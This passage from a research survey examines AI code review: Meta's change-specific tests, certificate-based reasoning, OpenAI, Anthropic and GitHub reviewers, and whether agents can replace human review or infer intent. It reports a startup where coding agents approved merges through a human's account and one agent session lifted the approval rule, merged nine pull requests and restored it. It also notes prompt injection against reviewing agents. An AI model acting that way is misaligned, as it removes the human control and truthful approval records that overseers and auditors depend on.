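| Hardening tests aimed at planted bugs | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
| Inferred intent and risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, tests written for a specific change yield four times as many candidates as hardening tests. That figure applies to hardening tests that had to cover new code or detect planted bugs. Tests written for a specific change yield only about twice as many candidates as hardening tests with no such requirement. The inferred intent seems to matter more, since it nearly doubled the share of changes with a candidate compared with dodgy diff.

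Most candidates are false alarms. For example, a model may write a test that requires keys to be in a particular order or that simulates another part of the system incorrectly. Meta filters the candidates with fixed rules and with several models used as judges. One suspicious sign is a value that changes from true to false although the patch did not edit the expression that defines it. Another is any change in behaviour from a patch described as only reorganising code. The filters reduced the amount that people had to read by about 70%.

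In September and October 2025, Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 candidates. Eight, or about one in five, were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. A false alarm took an engineer only a few minutes, which makes the low success rate easier to accept. Instead of reading a test, the engineer read a description of the change in behaviour and answered whether it was expected. TiCoder's questions are similar, except that Meta's engineers judged what a finished patch had done. Meta ran the tests only on changes that a separate model had rated as risky, so the success rate might be lower for ordinary patches.

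### Reasoning about code without running it

A tool that runs two versions of a program must first build both and install their dependencies. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) examines how well an agent can judge a patch by reading alone. In the main task, the agent had to decide whether two patches for the same bug are equivalent, meaning that every test in the project gives the same result with both. The agent could search and read the whole repository but could not run any of its code.

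An agent that reasons freely can simply assert that a function behaves as its name suggests. Ugare and Chandra instead gave the agent a template, which they call a semi-formal certificate. It has to fill in:

- premises that state what each patch changes and what the tests check
- for each test, whether it passes or fails with each patch, with a trace of the execution through the code
- a test whose result differs and the code responsible, or an argument that no such test exists
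- a conclusion that follows from the definition of equivalence

Their main example is Django issue 13670, in which Django had to print years before 1000 with two digits. Two patches returned these expressions:

```python
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]     # patch 1
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)        # patch 2
```

For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` would produce "0476", whose last two characters are "76". The other patch also produces "76", so an agent that reasoned freely concluded that the patches were equivalent.

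The template required the agent to trace the call to `format`, and the agent found that the same file defines a function with that name at line 340. Python uses this function instead of the built-in `format`. Django's function expects a date, so it raises an error when it receives the number 476. The test for early years would fail with patch 1 and pass with patch 2, so the patches are not equivalent.

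Ugare and Chandra measured accuracy on three tasks. Besides comparing patches, the agents located bugs from a failing test and answered questions about code.

| Task | Model | Free reasoning | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare 170 difficult pairs of patches | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Compare 200 agent patches with the correct patch | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
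| Locate every faulty region within five guesses (90 Java bugs) | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| Answer 15 questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |

The certificate helped Opus on every task, but it helped Sonnet only in comparing patches. On the 170 difficult pairs of patches, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% when the patches were equivalent, but only from 78.6% to 82.9% when they were not. The certificate mainly stopped the agent from reporting differences that did not exist, and helped it less in finding real ones. The agent also took 2.8 times as many steps with the certificate.

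Ugare and Chandra's own error analysis contradicts their claim that with a certificate the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". Some agents filled in the template without tracing the code fully, and others guessed what a library function did because they could not read its source. On one question, an agent carefully traced five functions and found a real edge case, but missed that later code already handled it. Only a reader checks the certificate, and that reader may find a long wrong argument more convincing than a short one.

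The 93% figure also comes from an easier task than review, because the agent compared each patch with the developers' correct solution, which a reviewer of a new pull request doesn't have. In a task closer to review, He and colleagues tested the template by having an agent read a patch and the tests and predict whether the tests would pass. They used two sets, each with equal numbers of good and bad patches. When Opus 4.8 reasoned freely, it was right 69.5% of the time on the first set and 65.5% on the second, compared with 68.8% and 69.0% with the template. Each figure comes from a single run, so these differences may be due to chance.

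### Evidence that a program has reproduced

He and colleagues propose a stricter kind of certificate, which the model can't complete just by writing in it. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary program that carries out the model's tool calls. In their system, the model proposes entries for the certificate, and the harness decides whether to admit them and grades the evidence:

- An entry is "filled" if it contains only the model's own words.
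- It is "cited" if it also refers to a line of code that exists.
- It is "witnessed" if the harness has run something and observed the result.

A model that only writes that it reproduced a crash is rated no higher than "cited". The harness also rejects a verdict that contradicts the certificate, such as approval of a patch after the model has recorded that a test would fail. Anyone can later recheck the verdict from the certificate without rerunning the model.

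Requiring a citation is still a low standard, because the harness checks only that the cited line exists, not that it supports the claim. He and colleagues also applied the system to predicting test results without letting the agent run code. With it, the weaker model, GLM-5, rejected nearly three times as many of the bad patches in one set. Opus 4.8 reached about 71% accuracy on both sets, hardly better than free reasoning on one of them.

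The "witnessed" grade works better. He et al. collected SonarQube and Infer warnings on 30 Java projects and had an agent using GLM-5 write a small program to trigger each suspected fault. For a crash, the harness ran the program and accepted it only if the error arose at the line in the warning. The agent reproduced 293 of 475 suspected uses of a missing value (61.7%) and 62 of 117 suspected resource leaks. An agent with the same model and an ordinary command line reproduced 253 and 58 respectively, at more than twice the cost per warning.

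They also tested the system on 142 pairs of small programs, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. It reproduced the fault in all 142 faulty versions and in none of the repaired ones, although the agent tried to reproduce it in 138 of them.

This gives a reviewer an input she can run herself instead of a warning that may be false. A harness could test the alarm about `show_list` in the same way, by entering `x' OR 'a'='a` and checking whether other people's numbers come back. But if the agent fails to reproduce a fault, the warning may still be true, and a reproduced crash may depend on an input that no real user could supply.

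### Model reviewers in use

Companies now use models to review large numbers of pull requests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of its coding models. CriticGPT (2024), an earlier critic model, influenced the methods but handled simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use.

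Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

```
value = P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another ten. If the bug would waste an hour later, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If the bug would waste only ten minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. A comment about a typo that would waste one minute is not worth making, even if it is certainly correct.

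OpenAI uses separate checkers to train its coding models and to review their work for people. During training, false alarms do little harm and the checker can receive extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer able to search the repository and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

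At OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's agent Codex and 53% for those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's work. However, when they reduced the reviewer's computing budget in another experiment, its detection of known bugs declined faster in Codex's code than in code written by people. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, and neither measurement includes bugs that both overlook.

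Anthropic, which develops Claude, has several agents examine a pull request in parallel, each for a different class of problem. A further step then checks the findings against how the code actually behaves, and the review takes 20 minutes on average, according to Anthropic's help pages. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, according to InfoQ (2026), but the true share may be higher because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. InfoQ also quotes doubts about whether a price of $15 to $25 per pull request is practical for teams with many changes.

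The companies differ on whether a model may approve a change. Anthropic's reviewer never approves one, and Anthropic calls approval "still a human call". Since September 2026, GitHub has let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026). The feature is off by default, and new commits cancel the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent, so a project could have one Copilot agent write a change and another review it.

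Some teams had already delegated approval less openly. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of the London startup where Manji is technical lead. For 71 of the 263 merges into the main version between 3 and 16 October 2026, the only approval came from a coding agent using his account. GitHub recorded these approvals as ordinary approvals by Manji.

### Whether agents will replace human reviewers

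*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that projects should stop requiring a person to review most changes, partly because human review achieves little for the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working time on review, and changes often wait more than a day for a response. A 2015 study at Microsoft concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic, and most review comments concern style, small improvements and questions about intent. An agent can read the whole repository and its history, run the tests and fix the problems it finds, at any hour.

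He also considers human review of agents' code unworkable. Agents produce plausible code faster than people can examine it, so a queue builds up and reviewers start to approve whatever looks tidy and passes the tests. The project then loses the agents' speed without gaining any real assurance. He proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person when it is uncertain or the risk is high. People would still make decisions about architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received.

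Monperrus addresses several objections. Models can overlook bugs without any sign of doubt, so he would require agreement among several independent reviewers and train them to admit uncertainty. GitHub has since moved in this direction with a version of Copilot's reviewer that combines independent models (Releasebot, *GitHub Release Notes*, 2026). He has no full answer to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or other text in the code. He responds to the objection that agents lack architectural judgement by arguing that people rarely exercise it during review either, and that design documents are a better place for it.

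His criticism of human review is stronger than his evidence that agents do better. He presents no new experiment, and the studies he cites for the quality of model reviewers date from 2022 and 2023. He calls agents' reviews deterministic, but Becker and colleagues found their model judges non-deterministic and hard to verify. Opus 4.8 predicted test results with roughly 71% accuracy, which also suggests that an agent should run the code before approving a change.

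One reply to Monperrus is that finding bugs was never the main purpose of review. The blogger ezyang (2025), writing before Monperrus's paper, sees review as a way for people on a project to align with each other. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead.

A better reply comes from the two engineers who review code at Manji's startup. Both use agents, and one leaves line-by-line reading to them. Both told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. One engineer ran a new test five times, and it failed three times although the automatic checks had passed. In other useful reviews, the same engineer compared the program's claims with real financial data. The other engineer tried boundary values, and found little benefit in reading only the changed lines, "like a model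 would". Two engineers at one company are weak evidence, but their account explains how human review can be mostly useless, as Monperrus believes, and occasionally decisive.

An agent could also repeat a test five times or try boundary values, so Monperrus could accept these examples and add such checks to the reviewing agent's work. More checks would not reveal a requirement that the developer has never written down. If she wants [1,3,4] and nothing in the repository or the request shows it, every independent agent may approve a function that returns [1,2,3,4]. Monperrus makes an exception for requirements that no agent has received, and this change falls under it, but a reviewing agent may have no way to recognise that.

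## Requiring a person who understands and answers for the change

A project can refuse to merge a change until a person has read it, understood it and agreed to answer for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guidelines of Debian, a Linux distribution, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require human review of every pull request. The software company StrongDM instead instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

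### What a reviewer decides besides correctness

Tests and proofs don't check whether a change should be made at all. Suppose the developer's lists contain repeated numbers only because a form on the website saves each entry twice. `remove_duplicates` would pass its tests and its proof would succeed, but it would hide the repeats in one place and leave the form broken. A colleague who knows about the form would reject the function and fix the form instead.

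Reviewers seem to spend more of their effort on such questions than they used to. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. They asked 322 of them how review had changed since AI began to write code. In this group, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent (14% disagreed), and 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a pull request addresses the right problem (15% disagreed). In addition, 44% said that authors discuss designs with them less in advance (20% disagreed), so a review may be the first time anyone but the author considers the design.

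Review also spreads knowledge of the system. Once a colleague has reviewed `remove_duplicates`, two people know why it exists and which list it should return, so the project keeps that knowledge if one of them leaves. AI may be weakening this benefit. Half of the developers in the survey said review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. The question was about coding approaches, though, and a reviewer who learns no new ones can still learn how the system works.

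Finally, a reviewer can answer for the change. If the function later drops numbers that a customer needed, somebody has to find out why, decide whether to undo the change, and explain the mistake. Tests and proofs can help that person but can't replace them.

### What reviewers accept as evidence

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they decide to approve a change. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each respondent answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests produced mainly by AI, so the survey compares each person's answers about the two kinds.

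| Respondent's answer | Pull requests by people | Pull requests by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has high or very high trust at first | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks approval while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
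| Stops reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The rows about doubt concern a part of the change that is probably right but the reviewer cannot verify in time. Overall, 64.9% of respondents trusted AI pull requests less at first, 24.3% trusted both kinds equally, and 10.9% trusted AI ones more.

More respondents ran or inspected tests when they checked difficult logic written by an AI (65.0%) than when they checked a person's (52.1%), but fewer accepted tests as their main reason to approve the AI's code. Rahman and colleagues explain that a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without settling whether to approve it. For example, an agent's test may be based on the same misreading of the request as its code.

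They call this a problem of evidence ownership. An agent can attach a passing test to a patch, but a person owns that evidence only if she can say what the test establishes and defend it. The developer would own a test for `remove_duplicates` if she could explain that she chose [1,3,4] because the calling code needs the numbers that occur once. Neither an "AI-generated" label nor a polished description provides that ownership.

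Respondents looked for a person who understood the agent's change and could answer for it. The prompter's expertise influenced the trust of 57.5% of them, while the AI tool's reputation influenced only 32.3%. But they expected less from a prompter than from a human author. If the logic was difficult, 70.9% would ask an author for clarification, while only 50.0% would ask a prompter.

A name alone did not reassure reviewers much either. When asked what they would most like to receive before reviewing an AI's change, 33.9% chose an explicit statement that somebody can explain and maintain it, compared with 16.3% for a person's change. A named maintenance owner was the choice of 12.6% for an AI's change and 13.8% for a person's.

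These findings describe what reviewers say they do. Respondents always saw the question about human work first, with the AI version on the same page, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the difference. They may also have pictured larger or riskier changes when they thought of AI. Rahman and colleagues therefore don't claim that AI authorship causes the differences, and they note that experiments that vary only the label on the code have had mixed results. The shift from tests to personal reasoning is one of the firmer findings, because those options had the same wording in both versions.

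### Does the evidence fit the change?

The survey can't show whether agents' pull requests really come with weaker evidence. Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure this in *VeeReview* using the V-Model, a systems-engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with the tests that check it. Their tool, also called VeeReview, looks for four such pairs in a pull request. A pair is "matched" if the tool finds both the work and its check, and "build-only" if it finds only the work.

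In a patch to `remove_duplicates`, the developer's request is a requirement, and her confirmation of [1,3,4] would be acceptance evidence. The new function body is a module change, which calls for a unit test that tests only that code. A fixed rule evaluates this pair of module change and unit test using the changed files and the names of existing test files. A language model evaluates the other three pairs using the code, the description, any linked issue and the results of automatic checks.

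Dautovi and Wu compared agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository, created within 90 days of each other and preferably similar in size. For the human group, they excluded bots and anyone who had used an agent in that repository. Of the 3,760 agent pull requests in their sample, 1,454 had a suitable match, and these pairs came from 741 repositories.

They had predicted that agents would leave more work unchecked, but VeeReview reported the opposite. The table gives the build-only share of the pull requests to which each pair applied.

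| Work and its check | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| System design and system test | 56.8% | 70.1% |
| Architecture and integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Module design and unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% |

Dautovi and Wu's main analysis found no statistically significant difference for architecture. More seriously, VeeReview failed the accuracy test they had set in advance. Two people independently labelled 25 pull requests, then settled their disagreements with Dautovi. VeeReview agreed with the final labels in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the pair, short of the required 80%. The two people's independent labels also hardly agreed, scoring 0.154 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When Dautovi and Wu reran the tool on the same pull requests, the verdicts differed in a quarter of the comparisons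 between runs.

So the study doesn't establish that agents check their work better than people do, though it provides better evidence about how presentation affects a model that judges pull requests. Agents linked an issue in 29.7% of their pull requests, compared with 11.6% for people, and included tests more often. After Dautovi and Wu adjusted for these differences and for size, the agents' lead in matched pairs shrank by 34% to 60% when the model judged. Under the fixed rule, which ignores the description, a lead of 6.1 percentage points became a deficit of 1.2, which is indistinguishable from zero.

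Even with written definitions, the two people could not agree on whether a change came with the right checks. A project that requires a reviewer to confirm this will also get different answers from different reviewers.

### What an approval proves

GitHub's record of an approval contains an account, a version of the code and a time, which do not establish that a person accepted the change. At Manji's London startup, his coding agents submitted the only approval for 71 of 263 merges. All 263 met the company's rule, which required a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its clients' data, and planned to offer approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change.

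One of Manji's agents would review a colleague's pull request, confirm that the automatic checks had passed and submit the approval through his account. Manji sometimes made the decision himself and sometimes left it to the agent. He kept no record of which, and GitHub has no field for it. Nobody can now establish who decided on each of the 71 merges, so the number that lacked human judgement is unknown. In 57 of them, the change also carried marks of an agent's work, so an agent had probably written much of the code too.

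Approvals from the company's engineers were ambiguous too. The engineer who leaves line-by-line reading to agents also has them draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to post it, so an approval shows only that a person accepted the change. The same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise be taken as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

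The agents could also change the rule itself, because Manji's account had administrator rights. On 25 September, an agent session lifted the approval requirement for administrators. It and its helper agents merged nine pull requests before restoring the requirement about two hours later.

Manji suggests giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of people, and requiring each person's decision to come through a channel that no agent can use. He had not yet tried these measures, and three days after the study ended, his agents were still using his account. The study covers a three-person team, and Manji directed the agents he was studying. It can't show how common the practice is, but any company whose agents share people's accounts could have the same gap in its records.

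### Reviewers who cannot keep up

The main objection to human review is that there are too few people to review all the code. The best measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month, and by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting.

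The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging. But these measures count only mistakes that somebody noticed. If a function returns the wrong list without raising an error, it may be a long time before anyone reverses the change. The measures also don't show whether developers still understand their system. These limits weaken the argument that the lost scrutiny had achieved little, which Monperrus, who expects agents to replace human reviewers, could make from these results.

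Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for that audience. Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that people can't keep up. However, the company records that He and colleagues analysed show the same pressure.

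In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Public repositories give a different impression:

- *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people had produced with AI. Of those merged, 79.0% had no review or comment from anyone except their creator.
- Duma and colleagues, whom Manji cites, found that most of the AI-generated pull requests they studied had no human review.
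- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The share of pull requests with a review by a second person was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes.

These results can be compatible, because a developer who reads her agent's code before opening a pull request has reviewed it manually, even if GitHub shows no review by anyone else. Weighting the results by contributor also removes the 8.1-point gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it and that most people's AI-written changes get about as much review as other changes. Still, the records show that many pull requests had no second person who could block them, which makes it hard to believe that 44% of reviewers routinely block AI-written code over a remaining doubt, as they told Rahman and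 colleagues.

People can also review code without understanding much of it. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture and how far a failure could spread.

Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, argues that such a reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails, despite having had little control over it. This is a serious objection to making a named person answer for a change. If a reviewer has five minutes to check a thousand lines, the company knows whom to blame, but users are no better protected than if nobody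 had signed the change.

Developers disagree about who should be accountable. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it. The requester seems the better choice because she knows what she wanted, but she also has to understand the resulting code.

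### Smaller changes and selective review

One reply is to have people read smaller changes. Rahman and colleagues found that 57.7% of respondents consider the size of an AI's change when deciding how much to trust it, compared with 45.0% for a person's change. A reviewer can reason through the cases of a ten-line function but probably not those of a patch to 50 files.

Splitting a large change doesn't reduce the amount of code, though, and it can hide how the parts interact. Manji's agents once divided a user interface redesign into eight pull requests, each built on the one before. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged seven of them into the remaining one in 58 seconds, producing a change of 1,325 lines across 56 files. The engineer had to approve the combined version again, and the records can't show how closely anyone read it.

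Newman and colleagues recommend moving work to the author by requiring a round of AI review before a pull request is submitted. This would spare reviewers the simple mistakes. AI review alone has not solved the capacity problem, though. Developers in their survey who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The busiest reviewers may be the most likely to adopt AI review, so this finding doesn't show that it is useless.

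A more promising reply is to match the depth of review to the risk. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues summarise, designed a layered review workflow with 17 practitioners and then surveyed 43. The workflow helps reviewers decide where to look when a language model has edited several files. Rahman and colleagues suggest a similar division, which they have not tested. A routine change might need only a short note on its origin and tests, while a change that affects security or moves stored data might need stated assumptions and a review by the person responsible for that area.

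CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that the company already works this way and ships most of its low-risk changes without human review. He would have changes to payments, access rights, database structure or shared interfaces reviewed by an engineer who owns that part of the system, no matter who wrote the code. The company also counts the defects that each engineer introduces. Anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must have their work reviewed by a person until their record improves.

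Such a scheme depends on recognising the risky changes, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need more scrutiny. `remove_duplicates` can cause billing errors even though its single line of ordinary Python looks harmless. If the billing code passes it a list of prices, a customer who buys two items at the same price will pay for only one of them, or for neither, depending on the version. A project should therefore judge the risk of a change partly by which code calls the changed function, and a static analyser can often list the callers.

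Many open-source projects, which take contributions from strangers as well as colleagues, now have rules about AI. Rahman and colleagues report that these policies generally permit AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and accept responsibility. In the research they cite, projects that adopted such policies had more disclosure and longer review discussions. The policies may not have caused the difference, because projects that care about review may be more likely to adopt one.

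Disclosure also depends on contributors marking their work consistently. At Manji's company, 428 of the 786 merged pull requests came from his account with no mark showing that an agent was involved. He could check 342 of these against saved records, and an agent had opened 330 of them. Some agent sessions added the mark automatically and others didn't, so nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

Rahman and colleagues want policies to require more than a label. The person who submits an AI-generated change should say which claims she checked, what evidence supports them and what remains uncertain. For `remove_duplicates`, she could write that an agent produced the function and its tests, that she chose [1,3,4] after reading the code that calls the function, and that she has not tried it on long lists. A reviewer could then start by testing long lists and ask her about the rest.

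## Whether intent can be recovered without asking

A developer who chooses [1,3,4] after reading the code that calls `remove_duplicates` has worked out what the function should do without asking anyone, and an agent can read the same code. Roychoudhury's group expects that agents can usually infer the intent from the issue and the code, and builds its agents accordingly. Lahiri doubts this, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

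Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, defend inference with a case where asking the user would hardly help. An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments went through and only the response got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user couldn't have told the agent this because they don't know it. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the task requires and look for further evidence in the project.

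Lahiri could accept this example. Anybody would guess that the user wants customers to pay only once. The agent lacked only a fact about the payments, which it could find in the logs. The harder cases are choices that a sensible person could make either way, such as which list `remove_duplicates` should return.

### Many specifications fit the same code

Code records what a program does, including its bugs. Suppose the project already has a version of `remove_duplicates` that keeps the numbers occurring exactly once, together with three tests. Here are two possible rules for whether a number n belongs in the output:

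```python
numbers.count(n) == 1        # n occurs exactly once
numbers.count(n) % 2 == 1    # n occurs an odd number of times
```

If the function returns each number at most once and preserves the order, the rules give these results:

| Input | Existing test? | Exactly once | Odd number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | Yes | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] |
| [1,2,3,2,4] | Yes | [1,3,4] | [1,3,4] |
| [5,5] | Yes | [] | [] |
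| [7,7,7] | No | [] | [7] |

The purpose of the odd-number rule is clear only when one knows where the lists come from. Suppose a shop logs an order's number each time a customer places, cancels or reinstates the order. An order is open if its number appears in the log an odd number of times. The existing function leaves out every reinstated order, but all its tests pass. An agent that infers the specification from the function and its tests will probably describe this bug as the intended behaviour.

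More tests would rule out more specifications, but never all the wrong ones, because for any finite set of tests there is a wrong specification that agrees with all of them and differs from the intended one on some other input.

The same problem affects tests that an agent writes for existing code. The agent can run the function on [7,7,7], get an empty list and record it as the expected output. The test then passes until somebody fixes the bug. Daikon, which infers properties from observed runs, has this limitation by design. Lahiri argues that language models can overcome it because they also reason about what the code is meant to do.

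The experiment on real Java bugs by Endres and colleagues partly supports him. GPT-4 caught the most bugs when its prompt included the buggy code, so it did not always copy the fault in that code. The comments in the source code gave it an independent description of the intent. But the experiment can't show how often the model copied a fault, because an assertion that copied one would normally have failed on the repaired program, and so would an assertion with some other mistake.

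### What the rest of the project rules out

An agent has more evidence of intent than one function and its tests. If the calling code reads `open_orders = remove_duplicates(order_log)`, the name `open_orders` suggests that reinstated orders should remain. Documentation of the log, or an old change described as "Count reinstated orders as open", would be almost conclusive. Endless specifications fit the three tests, but very few would make sense to somebody who had read all this. In a talk that Păsăreanu and colleagues summarise, Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft similarly said that users of program synthesis express their intent through examples, context and the broken program they want repaired, as well as through words.

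Human developers work from the same material and manage to maintain systems whose authors have left. If a new employee can infer what a function is for, it seems unreasonable to say an agent can't do so in principle. But the comparison is limited, because the employee also remembers meetings and customers' complaints, and can ask a colleague when the code is unclear.

Liu and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much a project reveals about what its user wants, based on 100 recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project and roughly half could not, so both kinds are common. The 52% figure may be too high, because a requirement looks easier to infer once somebody has stated it.

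### Vague requests, with and without questions

Several experiments remove information from a request and measure what agents can do without it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to summarise the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified so vaguely that an agent should not be able to solve them from the summary. Agents worked from the original issue, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user who answered questions using the original issue. In the third setting, the prompt required agents to ask questions.

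All six models solved significantly more issues when they asked questions than when they had only the summary, with a relative gain of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its success rate on the original issues, while Llama 3.1 70B recovered only 54%. But the models rarely asked unless told to. In a separate test with both complete and vague issues, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the vague ones when the prompt merely allowed questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the prompt encouraged it.

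Qwen sometimes guessed correctly. For an issue about two-digit years in dates, it recalled the relevant internet standards and supplied the missing rule. It may have inferred the rule, but the solution may also have been in its training data, since these issues and their fixes are public.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed particular kinds of information from the same benchmark's issues. An agent solved 23.7% of 700 altered issues, compared with 43.8% when it had the full descriptions. Missing details of the error seemed to matter about three times as much as missing statements of the expected behaviour, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from missing facts about the failure. An agent can sometimes recover these by running the program, but it cannot run anything to find out which result the user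 would prefer.

*Ambig-SWE* found that real vague issues contain more code snippets, error messages and file names than artificial ones, so an agent has more to infer from. The evidence on what real issues leave out is less clear. *Asking What Matters* examined 112 issues that experts had marked as vague, but its table and text disagree on whether 33% or 65% of them omitted the expected behaviour.

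#### When the answer is in only one place

Two benchmarks from 2026 control where the missing information can be found. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has three to five gaps in each task, such as the value that a parser should return when it fails. Agents cannot look up or guess the answers and can get them only by asking a simulated colleague.

TiGanEval, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, does the reverse. Each of its 64 tasks has five requirements, and the first instruction covers at most two. The simulated user doesn't know the others, but an agent can discover all of them from the code, the records or experiments. The table includes only the software tasks from HiL-Bench and only the eight strongest models on TiGanEval.

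| Benchmark | Where the missing information is | Success with full information | Success with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | With the simulated colleague | 67.3–84.7% | 1.3–9.4% |
| TiGanEval | In the project | 60.9–82.8% | 3.1–28.1% |

Agents had three attempts at each HiL-Bench task, while the TiGanEval figures count only the first submission. TiGanEval also counts a task as solved only if all five requirements hold. The best model, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, met 69.4% of the individual requirements but solved 28.1% of the tasks.

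These results can't show how often real intent is recoverable, since the researchers decided in advance where to put it. They do show that agents handle both situations badly. On HiL-Bench's software tasks, the models resolved only 24% to 36% of the gaps by asking. On TiGanEval, they often had the evidence and misused it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs:

- In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.
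- In 21, a program that the agent ran printed the violation, and the agent never fixed it.
- In 11, the agent repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it.
- In 10, it followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.

An agent's failure to infer a requirement is weak evidence that the requirement exists only in somebody's head, because a better agent might have inferred it from the same files.

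#### Reading first, then asking

Inferring intent and asking about it also depend on each other. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of database tasks and let it ask questions. It resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database but only 11% when it had just the task description, because most gaps became visible only during the work. The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* tended to read the code first and ask only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and got nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder got with six.

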